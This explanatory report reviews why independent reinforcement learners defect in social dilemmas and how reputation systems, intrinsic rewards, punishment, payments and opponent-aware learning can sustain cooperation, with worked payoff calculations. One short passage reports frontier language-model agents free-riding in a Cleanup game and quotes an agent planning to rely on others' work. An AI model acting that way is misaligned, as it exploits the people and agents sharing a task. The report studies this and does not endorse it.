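# Reputation and Intrinsic Reward as Ways to Get Learning Agents to Cooperate

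## Why self-interested learners fail to cooperate

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, programs called agents learn by trial and error while other agents learn in the same environment. Each agent usually receives its own reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. This works well enough when all the agents gain from the same outcomes, but badly in mixed-motive games, where their interests partly agree and partly conflict. In these games, everyone would gain if everyone cooperated, yet each player does better by leaving the effort to the others. Agents that learn from their own reward alone tend to discover this and stop cooperating.

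Two of the many remedies researchers have proposed change what an agent learns from. Reputation gives an agent information about how a partner has treated others. Intrinsic reward is an extra term that the agent computes itself and adds to the game's payoff, so that it learns to pursue something other than its own winnings. Both address the same failure to cooperate, which is easiest to see in a game small enough to work out by hand.

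### A game with four coins each

In a public goods game the players pay into a common pool, the game multiplies the pool by a factor f, and every player gets an equal share of the result, including those who paid nothing. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, use a version with two players who hold 4 coins each. A player either cooperates, by contributing all 4 coins, or defects, by keeping them. For n players with e coins each, player i receives

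uᵢ = (f/n) · Σⱼ e·xⱼ + e·(1 − xᵢ)

where xⱼ is 1 if player j contributes and 0 if not. The first term is the share of the pool and the second is whatever the player kept. With two players and 4 coins, each contribution puts 2f coins into each player's hands. The payoffs to one player at four values of f are these:

| f | Both contribute | Only this player contributes | Only the partner contributes | Neither contributes |
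|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 14 | 7 | 11 | 4 |

At f = 1.5, each player gets 6 coins if both contribute and 4 if both defect. If only one contributes, the contributor ends with 3 and the defector with 7, because the defector kept its 4 and also got 3 from the pool.

Contributing costs a player 4 coins and returns 2f coins to that player, whatever the partner does, so a selfish player gains by contributing only when f exceeds 2. The pair together gets back 4f coins, so it gains from the contribution whenever f exceeds 1. When f is between 1 and 2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does best by defecting, whatever the partner does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Neither player should contribute when f is below 1, and both should when it is above 2. An agent that cannot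 tell which of these games it is playing faces a further problem.

Much of the literature on reputation uses a different-looking game, the donation game, in which cooperating costs the actor c and gives the partner b, with b larger than c. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, fix c at 1 and vary b. The two games are the same for f between 1 and 2. Take mutual defection, at 4 coins, as the baseline. A contribution then costs its maker 4 − 2f coins net and hands the partner 2f, so

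b/c = 2f / (4 − 2f) = f / (2 − f)

At f = 1.5, the cost is 1 coin and the benefit is 3, so the benefit-to-cost ratio is 3. A ratio of 5 corresponds to f ≈ 1.67 and a ratio of 10 to f ≈ 1.82 (own calculation). The ratio climbs steeply as f nears 2, which matters when comparing experiments that report f with those that report the ratio.

A stag hunt is a gentler dilemma. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives a version in which two cooperators get 4 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone cooperator gets 0 while its partner gets 3. Defecting against a cooperator earns 3 instead of 4, so the only reason to defect is fear that the partner will. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by changing its choice alone. With these payoffs, a player should cooperate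 if it thinks the chance that its partner will cooperate is above one half (own calculation). In the four-coin game at f = 1.5, a player who contributes loses a coin however much it trusts the others. Anastassacos and colleagues argue that a reputation system makes the prisoner's dilemma resemble a stag hunt, which adds an equilibrium where both players cooperate but leaves the one where both defect.

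### How a learner comes to defect

At each step of reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state (what it can see of its situation), picks an action, receives a number as its reward and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and training changes the policy to increase the reward collected over time. Later rewards count for less because they are multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. At γ = 0.99, the value used by both Orzan and colleagues and Anastassacos and colleagues, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight.

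Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for every state and action. The entry estimates the discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s and choosing the best-rated action from then on. After each step the agent revises the entry it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The bracket is the prediction error, which is the reward plus the best estimated future reward from the new state, minus the table's previous estimate. The learning rate α sets the fraction of this error that is added to the entry. An agent that always took its best-rated action might never find a better one, so the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε, which is called ε-greedy exploration.

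A table needs a separate row for each state, which is unworkable when the state is an image or a continuous quantity such as f. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs one value per action. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to reduce the same surprise. The network can be small; Orzan and colleagues use a single hidden layer of four units.

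The update has no term for the other player. An agent that learns this way is called an independent learner. It treats the other agents as part of its environment, even though they keep changing as they learn too.

Two such learners, A and B, play the four-coin game at f = 1.5. They observe nothing about each other, so there is one state and each agent has two entries, Q(C) for contributing and Q(D) for defecting. Every entry starts at 5. To keep the arithmetic short, α = 0.5 and γ = 0, so each update moves the entry for the chosen action halfway to the payoff. The numbers below were calculated for this report.

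| Round | A, B play | Payoffs | A's Q(C), Q(D) | B's Q(C), Q(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| 1 | D, C | 7, 3 | 5, 6 | 4, 5 |
| 2 | D, D | 4, 4 | 5, 5 | 4, 4.5 |
| 3 | C, D | 3, 7 | 4, 5 | 4, 5.75 |
| 4 | D, D | 4, 4 | 4, 4.5 | 4, 4.88 |
| 5 | D, D | 4, 4 | 4, 4.25 | 4, 4.44 |

In round 1 both agents face a tie, and by chance A defects while B contributes. A's estimate of defection rises and B's estimate of contribution falls, so both defect in round 2. The low payoff reduces A's estimate of defection until its two estimates tie again, and in round 3 A contributes and earns 3. (If the tie had broken the other way, A would have contributed one round later.) From round 4 on, both agents defect. Q(D) falls towards 4, the payoff for mutual defection, but never reaches it, so it stays above Q(C), which is already 4. If one agent now explores by contributing while the other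 defects, it earns 3 and its Q(C) drops further. *Learned Collusion* (2023) describes the same defection trap, in which occasional experiments against a partner that mostly defects confirm that defecting is best.

In round 1, A mistakenly credited all 7 of its coins to its own defection, when 3 of them came from a contribution that B was about to stop making. Anastassacos and colleagues give two reasons why learners end up defecting in social dilemmas. The first, which explains A's mistake, is that the update values each action as though the partner's behaviour will stay the same. The second is that early behaviour is erratic, so an agent's first experiences are a poor guide to the policies its partners will settle on.

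### How firm the result is

Experiments mostly agree with the trace. Orzan and colleagues trained a pool of ten agents, drawn two at a time, and their tabular Q-learners converged to defection at f = 1.5 and to cooperation at f = 3.5. However, their DQN agents contributed 78% of the time at f = 1.5, even without reputation or intrinsic reward. Orzan and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. DQN is not guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium, and the networks trained on every f from 0.5 to 3.5, a range with more cooperative games than competitive ones, so behavior learned in the cooperative games may have carried over to the competitive ones.

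Theory also suggests that self-interested learners can sometimes cooperate. Suppose that after round 5 of the trace both agents explore by contributing in the same round. Each earns 6, Q(C) jumps to 5, above Q(D), and both go on contributing until one of them tries defection again. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, analyse a related effect in the same game, with 2 dollars each instead of 4 coins and Q-learners that have no memory of past play. When both agents switch to defecting at nearly the same time, their estimates for defection fall quickly because they update them constantly. They seldom update their estimates for cooperation, which stay where they were when the partner still cooperated. Cooperation soon has the higher estimate, and both agents return to it.

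Proofs for a continuous-time approximation with agents that start out identical show that mutual defection is always a steady state. They also show that when the exploration rate ε is below 1 − √((2 − f)/f), some starting values lead instead to a state in which the agents cooperate at least half the time. At f = 1.5 that threshold is about 0.42 (own calculation), far above the exploration rates that most experiments use, so starting values matter a good deal. The effect vanishes if the algorithm updates its estimates for both actions at the same speed.

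Self-interested learners can also come to cooperate if they remember past play. In *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) let the state be the pair of actions from the previous round. Their learner starts with a policy of always defecting but, given suitably optimistic Q-values, moves to the Pavlov policy, which cooperates after a round in which both players chose the same action and defects otherwise. Two Pavlov players cooperate indefinitely, and after a single slip they both defect for one round and then resume cooperating. For the four-coin game at f = 1.5, Pavlov can be stable only if γ exceeds 0.5 (own calculation), which is not demanding. However, the proof relies on self-play, in which both players act from one shared table and so are not independent learners. Bertrand and colleagues name this as their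 main limitation.

The claim that independent learners always defect is therefore too strong, even for two players and two actions. But defection is always a possible outcome, and avoiding it depends on starting values, exploration rates or a shared table. A designer cannot count on any of these when separate parties build the agents.

### Dilemmas that unfold over time

In a matrix game, cooperating is a single move, but in more complex settings an agent has to learn how to cooperate as well as whether to. Leibo and colleagues introduced the sequential social dilemma in 2017 to capture this. It is a game played over many steps by agents that see only part of the world. Whole policies count as cooperative or defecting, and their long-run payoffs satisfy the inequalities of a social dilemma.

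In one study, pairs of independent DQN learners trained on two social dilemma games. In Gathering, players collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes a rival. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey and earn more if both are close to it at the capture. After 40 million steps, the Gathering agents fired often where apples were scarce and less where they were plentiful. Agents that discounted the future less defected more in both games, presumably in Gathering because removing a rival brings a benefit only later. Network size had opposite effects in the two games, which the payoffs alone would not have predicted. Larger networks made Gathering agents more aggressive, since aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, but made wolves more cooperative, since hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone.

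*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) introduced the two games that later work uses most. In both, five agents share a grid where each apple is worth a reward of 1.

Cleanup is a public goods game. Apples grow in a field, but they grow more slowly as waste builds up in a river elsewhere on the map. Each episode begins with so much waste that no apples grow. An agent has to leave the field to clean the river, which earns it no direct reward, while the agents that stay eat the apples.

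Harvest is a commons. An empty cell regrows an apple with a probability of 0.05 per step if at least three apples remain nearby, 0.02 if there are two, 0.005 if there is one and zero if there are none, so a patch stripped bare stays bare for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Harvest follows an earlier common-pool game that Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) used to study groups of independent learners in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*.

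To check that these games are dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues trained some agents to cooperate and others to defect, by restricting what each could do, and plotted each kind's payoff against the number of cooperators in the group. Agents earned more when all cooperated than when all defected, but a lone defector among cooperators earned even more. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) reports the same pattern for human players in Cleanup.

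Hughes and colleagues trained ordinary self-interested agents with A3C, an algorithm that trains a network to output action probabilities directly, and the agents found no socially beneficial outcome in either game. The researchers point to two difficulties. The group must settle on cooperation together, and each agent must connect its current actions with consequences that arrive much later. The four-coin game has only the first difficulty. The second arises in Harvest because an agent that strips a patch gets the apples immediately, while the loss from the empty ground comes later.

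Self-interested learners still do poorly in newer work. In a four-agent Cleanup, *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) found that methods relying heavily on individual reward failed to learn effectively. With only two agents, the selfish learners in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) did worst of all the methods compared. Much more capable agents have a similar problem. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) put current frontier models into a Cleanup variant, where they cleaned actively at first but free-rode more with each trial, leaving fewer and fewer agents to do the work. One agent wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

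## The main ways to make cooperation pay for learners

Researchers have tried to remove the advantage of free-riding in five ways. They can change what an agent sees, by giving it a memory of its partner's actions or a reputation that summarises them. They can change what it is rewarded for, by adding an intrinsic reward. They can let agents choose whom they meet. They can let other agents retaliate against an agent, punish it or reward it. And they can change how an agent learns, so that its updates account for how a partner will respond. Many methods combine two or more of these.

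A donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1 makes the methods easier to compare. It is the four-coin game at f = 1.5 with 4 coins subtracted from every payoff. Two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 0. If only one player cooperates, it gets −1 and the defector gets 3. Whatever the partner does, a player gets 1 more by defecting. To favor cooperation, a mechanism has to reduce the payoff from defecting by more than 1 or raise the payoff from cooperating by more than 1, and the agent has to be able to learn the connection. The figures for this game below are this report's own calculations.

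### Retaliation by the same partner

Direct reciprocity means treating a partner as that partner has treated you. Its best-known form is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous action. An agent that defects once against tit-for-tat and then cooperates again gains 1 immediately. In the next round its partner defects, so the agent gets −1 instead of 2, a loss of 3. Defecting therefore lowers the agent's total discounted reward if 3γ > 1, where γ is the discount factor, or equivalently if γ is above one third.

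In a game like Cleanup, there is no single action for tit-for-tat to copy. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, therefore trained two policies before play. The defecting policy comes from two agents that each maximise their own reward, and the cooperative policy from two agents that each receive the sum of both rewards. Their method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), switches between the two policies during a game.

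The amTFT agent starts with the cooperative policy and keeps a running total of what its partner has gained by deviating from it. When the partner takes an unexpected action, the agent simulates the game forward many times from that action and many times from the cooperative one, then adds the difference in the partner's average reward to the total. Once the total passes a threshold, the agent defects for k steps, with k large enough that the partner loses more than it gained, and then cooperates again. In the donation game, one defection adds 1 to the total, and one round of mutual defection reduces the partner's reward by 2. A single round of punishment is therefore enough if γ is above one half, and longer punishments lower this minimum towards one third.

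Lerer and Peysakhovich tested amTFT in Coins, a game in which two players collect coins on a small grid. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin was their colour. Two amTFT agents averaged 63 points each, compared with 68 for two unconditional cooperators and 2 for two selfishly trained agents. A partner facing amTFT earned 33 points more by cooperating than by defecting, whereas a partner facing an unconditional cooperator earned 41 more by defecting. A new selfish learner also learned to cooperate when trained with a fixed amTFT agent.

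Tracking payoffs rather than individual actions mattered. A rival strategy defected forever once its partner took any action that its own cooperative policy would not have chosen. It scored only 2 points against itself because it treated harmless differences in play as defection.

The method depends on meeting the same partner for long enough to retaliate. It also requires a simulator of the game, an estimate of the partner's reward and, in training, access to both players' rewards. A 2026 method described below drops the last two requirements.

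### Choosing whom to play

If agents can choose their partners, a defector risks missing out on future games as well as facing retaliation. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained groups of self-interested agents with one network for choosing a partner and another for playing. The example they analyse closely has 20 agents. Each agent saw only the last action of every other agent. Agents could not refuse to play when chosen, and choosing a partner earned no reward in itself.

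When the experimenters paired agents at random, the agents quickly learned to defect. When agents could choose their partners, they also defected at first, and by about episode 2,500 they had learned to pick out cooperators and exploit them. Cooperators were therefore chosen for more games, which gave them more chances to meet each other. Exploitation fell steeply from about episode 5,000 as agents learned to retaliate. By episode 10,000 mutual cooperation was the most common outcome, and 90% of the agents chosen had cooperated in their previous game. After about 15,000 episodes most agents played something close to tit-for-tat, and most games ended in mutual cooperation.

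The payoffs in this experiment are those of the donation game with 1 added to each. The added point would make no difference if every agent played equally often, but popular agents play more. An exploited cooperator gets 0 from each extra game, but would get −1 without the added point. Popularity would then be a handicap during the exploitation phase, when cooperation has to get started. The experiment uses only one set of payoffs, so it doesn't show how much the result depends on the added point.

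Agents that explored too little failed to reach cooperation even with twice as many episodes. More exploration sped up the transitions but left less cooperation at the end.

Partner selection requires a visible record for each candidate, and a record of one action is easy to misread. An agent that defects against a defector looks the same afterwards as one that exploited a cooperator, so it is less likely to be chosen. Agents that always cooperated avoided this problem and earned the most for part of the training, although they relied on the retaliators to deter defectors. An agent might also cooperate occasionally just to attract partners to exploit. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) point out in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* that this possibility was left unexplored. Leung and colleagues (2026) study partner selection when agents have their own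 experience and only limited observations of other pairs, according to Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*.

### Punishment and public sanctions

Punishment takes reward away from an agent directly. Suppose cooperating in the donation game reduces an agent's own reward by 1, and a fine of 3 follows defection with probability q and cooperation with probability r. Cooperating then earns more reward than defecting when 3(q − r) > 1, so q must exceed r by more than 1/3. If defectors and cooperators are fined at the same rate, the fines don't change which action earns more, however large they are.

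Punishment also requires an agent to carry it out. Dasgupta and Musolesi gave groups of five DQN agents a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which punishing takes 3 from the target's reward and 10 from the punisher's. An agent that punished a defector received 7 back in one version, leaving it 3 worse off, and 12 in the other, leaving it 2 better off.

When agents lost 3 overall by punishing a defector, they failed to learn to punish and no group converged to cooperation, even in groups where punishing a defector improved an agent's reputation and agents could choose partners by reputation. When they gained 2 overall, every group converged to cooperation. This is the second-order free-rider problem, in which everyone gains when defectors are punished, but each agent does better if another agent does the punishing. The successful version solves the problem by rewarding the punisher. Since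 the target loses only 3, most of the punisher's reward of 12 has to come from outside the pair, either from an institution or as an intrinsic reward.

The experiment also compared punishment by an agent's own partner with punishment by an uninvolved third party. Third-party punishment produced more cooperation, and using both produced the most. But groups that had both kinds of punishment earned the least total reward, because some agents kept punishing cooperators and every punishment took away a lot of reward. Groups where only partners could punish earned the most, although they cooperated slightly less. The cooperation rate is therefore a poor measure of how well a group is doing when enforcement greatly reduces reward.

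In these experiments the designers decided which punishments were justified. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the agents decide this themselves. Each agent sees every punishment in the group and what the punisher saw just beforehand. It uses these examples to train a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would punish a given behaviour. The agent gets an intrinsic reward for punishing behaviour that its classifier predicts the group would punish, and a penalty for punishing any other behaviour. In the main experiments the penalty was twice as large as the reward.

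Vinitsky and colleagues tested these agents in two games. In the first, berries grow faster when more of the field is a single colour, but half the agents prefer red berries, half prefer green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. The second is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, in which the group does best by concentrating on one. In the berry game, the most common colour took up more than half the field on average, and groups earned more than ordinary learners in both games. Total punishment did not fall in either game, so the gain came from a change in who was punished and when.

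Agents did best when every punishment was public. Those that learned only from punishments they saw themselves did less well, but still better than ordinary learners. The group's earnings rose sharply and then fell unless the experimenters stopped training the classifier partway through. The shared norm could also be a bad one. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred, because the classifier had amplified an accidental early habit.

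Both kinds of punishment require agents that can recognise and harm an offender. Public sanctions also require a shared record of punishments, though no agent has to reveal its reward.

### Payments between agents

Agents can also pay one another to cooperate. In the donation game, a payment of more than 1 covers the cost of cooperating, and a payment of less than 3 leaves the payer better off than if its partner had defected. If each player pays 2 whenever the other cooperates, cooperating becomes the better choice against either action:

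| Arrangement | Both cooperate | Only this player cooperates | Only the partner cooperates | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Each pays 2 for the other's cooperation | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exchange of reward differences | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 |

Getting agents to make the payments is difficult. A payment that arrives after the partner has acted costs the payer 2 and brings nothing back in that round. Selfish agents will learn to pay only if they can connect their payments with later cooperation.

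*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways for agents to give each other incentives. In gifting, each agent has an extra action that sends reward to another agent. In Learning to Incentivize Other learning agents (LIO), each agent observes all the others' actions and learns a function that sets the incentives it gives them in response. In another scheme, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. By the paper's formula, the token must be worth at least 1, the cost of cooperating, in this donation game.

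Altmann and colleagues ran LIO on a prisoner's dilemma equivalent to a donation game with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2 (own calculation). LIO reached a high level of cooperation but lost it when they rescaled the payoffs.

Their own method, DRIVE, builds the exchange of rewards into the training procedure, so agents don't decide whether to take part. An agent that does at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with the difference between its own average reward and the reported one, and the two adjust their rewards by that amount. Suppose a defector has been exploiting a cooperator throughout an episode. The defector reports 3 and the cooperator's average is −1, so the difference is −4. The defector's reward falls to −1 and the cooperator's rises to 3, in effect swapping their rewards, as the last row of the table shows.

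All these methods need a way to send agents incentives, and an incentive affects learning only if the recipient's training counts it as reward. A designer can arrange this for their own agents, but it is harder when separate companies build the agents, since each would have to let outsiders change what its agent is trained to do. DRIVE also relies on agents to report their rewards honestly, because an exploiter could give up less by reporting a lower reward.

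### Learning that anticipates the partner

The methods described so far mostly leave the learning rule unchanged, so an independent learner still does not account for one benefit of reciprocating, that its partner may learn to cooperate in response.

In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2017, an agent models how a change in its own policy would alter its partner's next learning step. Suppose agent A cooperates with probability p after its partner B has cooperated, and with probability q after B has defected. Cooperating lowers B's payoff by 1 now and raises its expected payoff in the next round by 3(p − q). With a discount factor of γ, B will therefore learn to cooperate if 3γ(p − q) is greater than 1. At γ = 0.9, a difference of 0.4 between p and q is enough. A gains 3 each time B cooperates, so it benefits from increasing the difference,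 and a LOLA agent can learn to do this because it takes B's learning into account.

If the agents have no memory, p and q are the same and nothing A does changes B's incentive to defect. LOLA therefore depends on repeated meetings, as tit-for-tat does. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that it also requires knowledge of the partner's learning rule, and Altmann and colleagues exclude such methods from decentralised settings because they require access to the other agents' parameters. Competing developers have little reason to share their agents' learning rules or parameters. Morri and colleagues discuss a 2025 study by Meulemans and colleagues that extends the approach of accounting for a partner's learning to sequential social dilemmas.

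Morri and colleagues take a different route. Their method, reciprocal Q-augmentation (RQA), predicts the partner's actions without modelling how it learns, and uses no reward but the agent's own. The agent watches its partner's past behaviour and learns to predict the partner's response to each action it might take. It then uses its own value function twice, once from its own position and once with the roles exchanged, as if it were in the partner's place:

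Qᶜ = Q(own action, partner's action) + α · Q(partner's predicted action, own action)

The second term stands in for the partner's reward, which the agent can't see. In one round of the donation game, if the agent expects its partner to cooperate either way, cooperating scores 2 + 2α and defecting scores 3 − α. Cooperating scores higher when α is above one third, and the threshold is the same if the agent expects its partner to defect. The agent also learns a hostile policy by subtracting the second term instead of adding it.

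An RQA agent switches between its policies much as an amTFT agent does, but it adds up what it lost from its partner's defections rather than what the partner gained. In the donation game, the agent loses 3 and the partner gains 1 in each round the partner defects. An RQA agent needs only its own reward to calculate its loss, and it uses its own cooperative policy to estimate what a cooperative partner would have done.

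The switch was essential when Morri and colleagues paired RQA with a self-interested agent trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Their prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the partner-selection experiment. Without the switch, the RQA agent earned 0.7 per round and its partner 3.7. With it, the pair earned a combined 5.99 out of a possible 6, even when both were learning at the same time. Two PPO agents earned a combined 2, the total payoff for mutual defection.

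The results were weaker in CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version of Cleanup on a small grid. Two PPO agents earned 14 in total, a PPO agent with a switching RQA partner earned 16, and one with an RQA partner that always used its cooperative policy earned 18. The spread across five runs was as large as ±5, so none of these differences is reliable. Still, the order is plausible, because the main difficulty in this game is dividing up the work, and retaliation doesn't help with that.

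RQA also did better in self-play than QMIX, a method that trains agents on their summed reward. However, the prisoner's dilemma should be easy for such a method, because cooperating raises the summed payoff by 2 whatever the partner does. QMIX's failure there probably has more to do with its settings or implementation than with shared reward itself, which makes RQA's advantage less impressive.

RQA has so far been limited to two players who see the whole state of the game and each other's actions. The players must also have the same available actions and similar incentives, because otherwise exchanging their roles would reveal little about the partner. However, the method still worked in matrix games where the two players' payoffs differed in size. The published policy update averages over the partner's action probabilities, which the agent would have to estimate if it can't see the partner's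 policy.

### Where reputation and intrinsic reward fit

Direct retaliation deters defection less as the number of possible partners grows. Suppose agents meet in random pairs every round and each remembers how every other agent last treated it. In a group of 100, an agent that defects meets the same partner again after 99 rounds on average. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the threat of retaliation outweighs the gain from defecting only in groups of up to 18 agents. At γ = 0.99 the limit is 198, but a learner would still have to connect a bad result with how it treated that partner long before.

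If reputations pass between partners, whichever agent a defector meets next can respond to the defection, and cooperation again requires a discount factor above one third. Reputation is therefore the natural choice when partners change often but keep recognisable identities, and when information about past conduct can reach the next partner. It doesn't require a payment channel or access to anyone's learning rule. Refusing to help a defector also saves an agent 1, whereas Dasgupta and Musolesi's punishers lost 10. This saving helps only if others can tell a justified refusal from ordinary selfishness, which depends on the rule that assigns reputations.

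Reputation is less useful when agents can't tell who did what, or when they can't withhold help from one agent without harming the rest. An agent that stops cleaning the river in Cleanup hurts the other cleaners as much as the free-riders. Intrinsic reward suits these cases better because agents don't need to identify or retaliate against anyone. But it requires control over how the agents are trained, and it is safest when one designer trains all of them. An agent trained to value its partner's payoff can earn much less than a partner without that training, as the RQA agent did when it earned 0.7 and its partner earned 3.7.

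The choice of intrinsic reward also depends on what the agents can observe. The simplest kind adds some of the other agents' rewards to an agent's own, so those rewards have to be visible. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that they may not be, because a company may treat its reward function as proprietary, the function may contain private user data, or the system may include people, who can't broadcast their rewards. The designer then needs an intrinsic reward that the agent can compute from its own payoffs or from behaviour it can see.

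## How a reputation system makes cooperation an equilibrium

Indirect reciprocity, a term the biologist Richard Alexander coined, means that an agent gives something up to help a partner and gets help in return from a third party. The partner may never be able to return the help, but others learn of it and become more willing to help the agent.

Most of the theory models evolution rather than learning. Each player follows a fixed strategy, and strategies that earn more become more common in the next generation. Researchers look for combinations of strategies and reputation rules that persist once a whole population has adopted them. Such stable combinations also matter for agents that learn from their own reward, because such an agent will gradually stop cooperating if another strategy earns it more.

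### Image scoring and its flaw

Much of the later work starts from a model in Nowak and Sigmund's (1998) *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*. In each round, a randomly chosen donor can give a randomly chosen recipient a benefit b at a cost c to itself. Every player starts with an image score of 0. Helping raises the donor's score by 1 and refusing lowers it by 1, whoever the recipient is. A player's strategy is a number k, and the player helps only recipients whose score is at least k.

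In one simulation, 100 players had 125 interactions per generation. Helping raised the recipient's payoff by 1 and lowered the helper's by 0.1. By generation 166, every player used the strategy k = 0, which helps anyone whose score is not negative. The same two players hardly ever met twice, so direct retaliation could not explain the result.

This cooperation did not last once the simulation allowed mutation. When nobody defects, players that check scores and players that help everyone behave identically and earn the same, so the players that help everyone can spread by chance. Once there are enough of these helpers, defectors can invade by accepting their help and giving none. Players that check scores then displace the defectors, and the cycle starts again.

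A deeper problem with image scoring is that a player loses as much score for refusing to help a defector as for refusing to help a cooperator. Nowak and Sigmund noted this themselves. Leimar and Hammerstein (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, argued that using these strategies would not be in a player's own interest. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by c and improves its score by the same amount whether the recipient's score is good or bad. If the improvement is worth more than c, the player should help everyone, and if it is worth less, the player should help no one. Either way, the player has no reason to look at the recipient's score, but cooperation survives only if players do look.

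*A tale of two defectors* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2003) showed that image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity once players make errors. Consider a simplified version in which each player is labelled good or bad according to whether it helped last time, and every player helps only partners labelled good. A player that meets a bad partner refuses to help and is labelled bad, so the next player to meet it refuses too. If a small fraction χ of labels are wrong, a share g of good labels becomes g(1 − χ) + (1 − g)χ after the next round of encounters. That share settles at one half, however rare the mistakes are (own calculation).

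In the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, where both players choose at once, members of this half-good population average 2 per encounter. A player that helped everyone would almost always have a good label and average about 4 (own calculation). Unconditional helpers could previously spread only by chance, but now they have a clear advantage, and they make the population easy to exploit.

The difficulty depends partly on how players meet. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Roberts, 2015) let players donate to anyone in their group or to no one, and found almost maximal cooperation with image scores. A player that can choose its recipient can avoid a defector without having a refusal recorded against it.

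### Judging a refusal by its target

If partners meet at random, the rule that assigns reputations has to distinguish a justified refusal from a selfish one. Under the standing rule, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, a player in good standing can refuse to cooperate with a partner in bad standing without losing its own good standing. Panchanathan and Boyd found that this rule keeps cooperation stable when players make errors, but noted that it requires players to know about the intent behind an action as well as the action itself.

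Under stern judging, an agent gets a good label for cooperating with a good partner or defecting against a bad one, and a bad label for anything else, including helping a bad partner. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) named the rule in *Stern-Judging*, though they trace a version of it to earlier work in economics. They point out that in every encounter, one move earns a good label and the other a bad one, and that a single good move can repair a bad reputation.

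Researchers sort assessment rules by how much information they use. A first-order rule, such as image scoring, uses only the action. Second-order rules, such as stern judging, also use the partner's label, and third-order rules add the actor's previous label. With two possible actions and two possible labels, a third-order rule covers eight cases, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such rules. In 2004 and 2006, Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched all of them, combined with every way of acting on the labels. They found eight combinations, now known as the leading eight, that keep cooperation stable. All eight distinguish justified from unjustified refusals, and image scoring is not among them. According to Pacheco and colleagues, only stern judging and a rule called simple standing keep cooperation stable without using the actor's previous label.

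Pacheco and colleagues then simulated competition between assessment rules, using 64 groups of 64 players with one third-order rule in force in each group. Within a group, players copied the strategies of those who earned more. Groups sometimes came into conflict, and the losing group's rule then moved towards the winner's. Stern judging was the most successful rule across the benefits and kinds of conflict they simulated.

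This is good evidence that the extra complexity of third-order rules isn't needed, but the conditions were favourable. One observer judged each action, was wrong one time in a thousand, and passed the verdict to the whole group without error. Theorists also agree less than the result suggests. In *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017) wrote that it was still unclear how to judge those who refuse to help the bad. Their proposed rule, Staying, leaves a player's label unchanged whenever its partner is bad.

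### Reading the codes

Anastassacos and colleagues write each rule as four binary digits and convert these to a decimal number. The labels 1 and 0 are called good and bad for convenience, but they have no preset meaning for an agent.

An assessment rule gives the actor's new label in each of four cases:

| Assessment rule | Defects against 0 | Defects against 1 | Cooperates with 0 | Cooperates with 1 |
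|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (0011) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 (1001) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 (1011) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

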